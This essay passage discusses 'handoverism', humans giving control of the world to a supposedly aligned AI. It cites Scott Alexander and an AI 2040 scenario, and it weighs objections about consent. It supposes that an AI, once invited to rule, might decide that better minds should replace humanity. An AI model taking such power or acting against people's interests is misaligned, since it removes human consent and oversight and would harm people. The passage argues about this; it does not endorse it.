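In the autumn of 2026, many people in San Francisco were arguing about handoverism, which would leave humans alive but put AI in charge. Teslo found outright successionism uncommon there, but reports that many people considered handing control to a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes.

She quotes Scott Alexander's essay "Against Against Handover", which considers several versions of a handover. In the one he seems to favour, people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned with what they want, and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". *AI 2040*, a scenario by several well-known AI safety researchers, also ends with humans willingly giving power to trustworthy machines. According to Torres, Alexander thinks the alternative, a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI, would bring "permanent civilizational childhood or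 an early grave".

Succession, in which machines replace us, calls for different qualities in a machine than handover, in which machines make the decisions. A successor has to be worth having instead of us. A brilliant mind that found humans tedious might meet that standard and still fail badly as a ruler, because a ruler has to be good to us.

The chief objection to handover is about consent. Teslo asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and at what point most of humanity would get to agree to it. Torres claims that nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people don't want AI to take over, though nobody has asked them and many have probably never considered the question.

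Handover can also lead to replacement. If an AI that arranged the world as it saw fit cared about excellence wherever it occurred, it might conclude that better minds should replace us. Alexander would presumably say that a fully aligned AI wouldn't do that. But then its makers must have given it some of the partiality towards humans that Page complained about in Musk. A perfectly impartial AI, though invited by us, would otherwise be in the same position as Williams's aliens.
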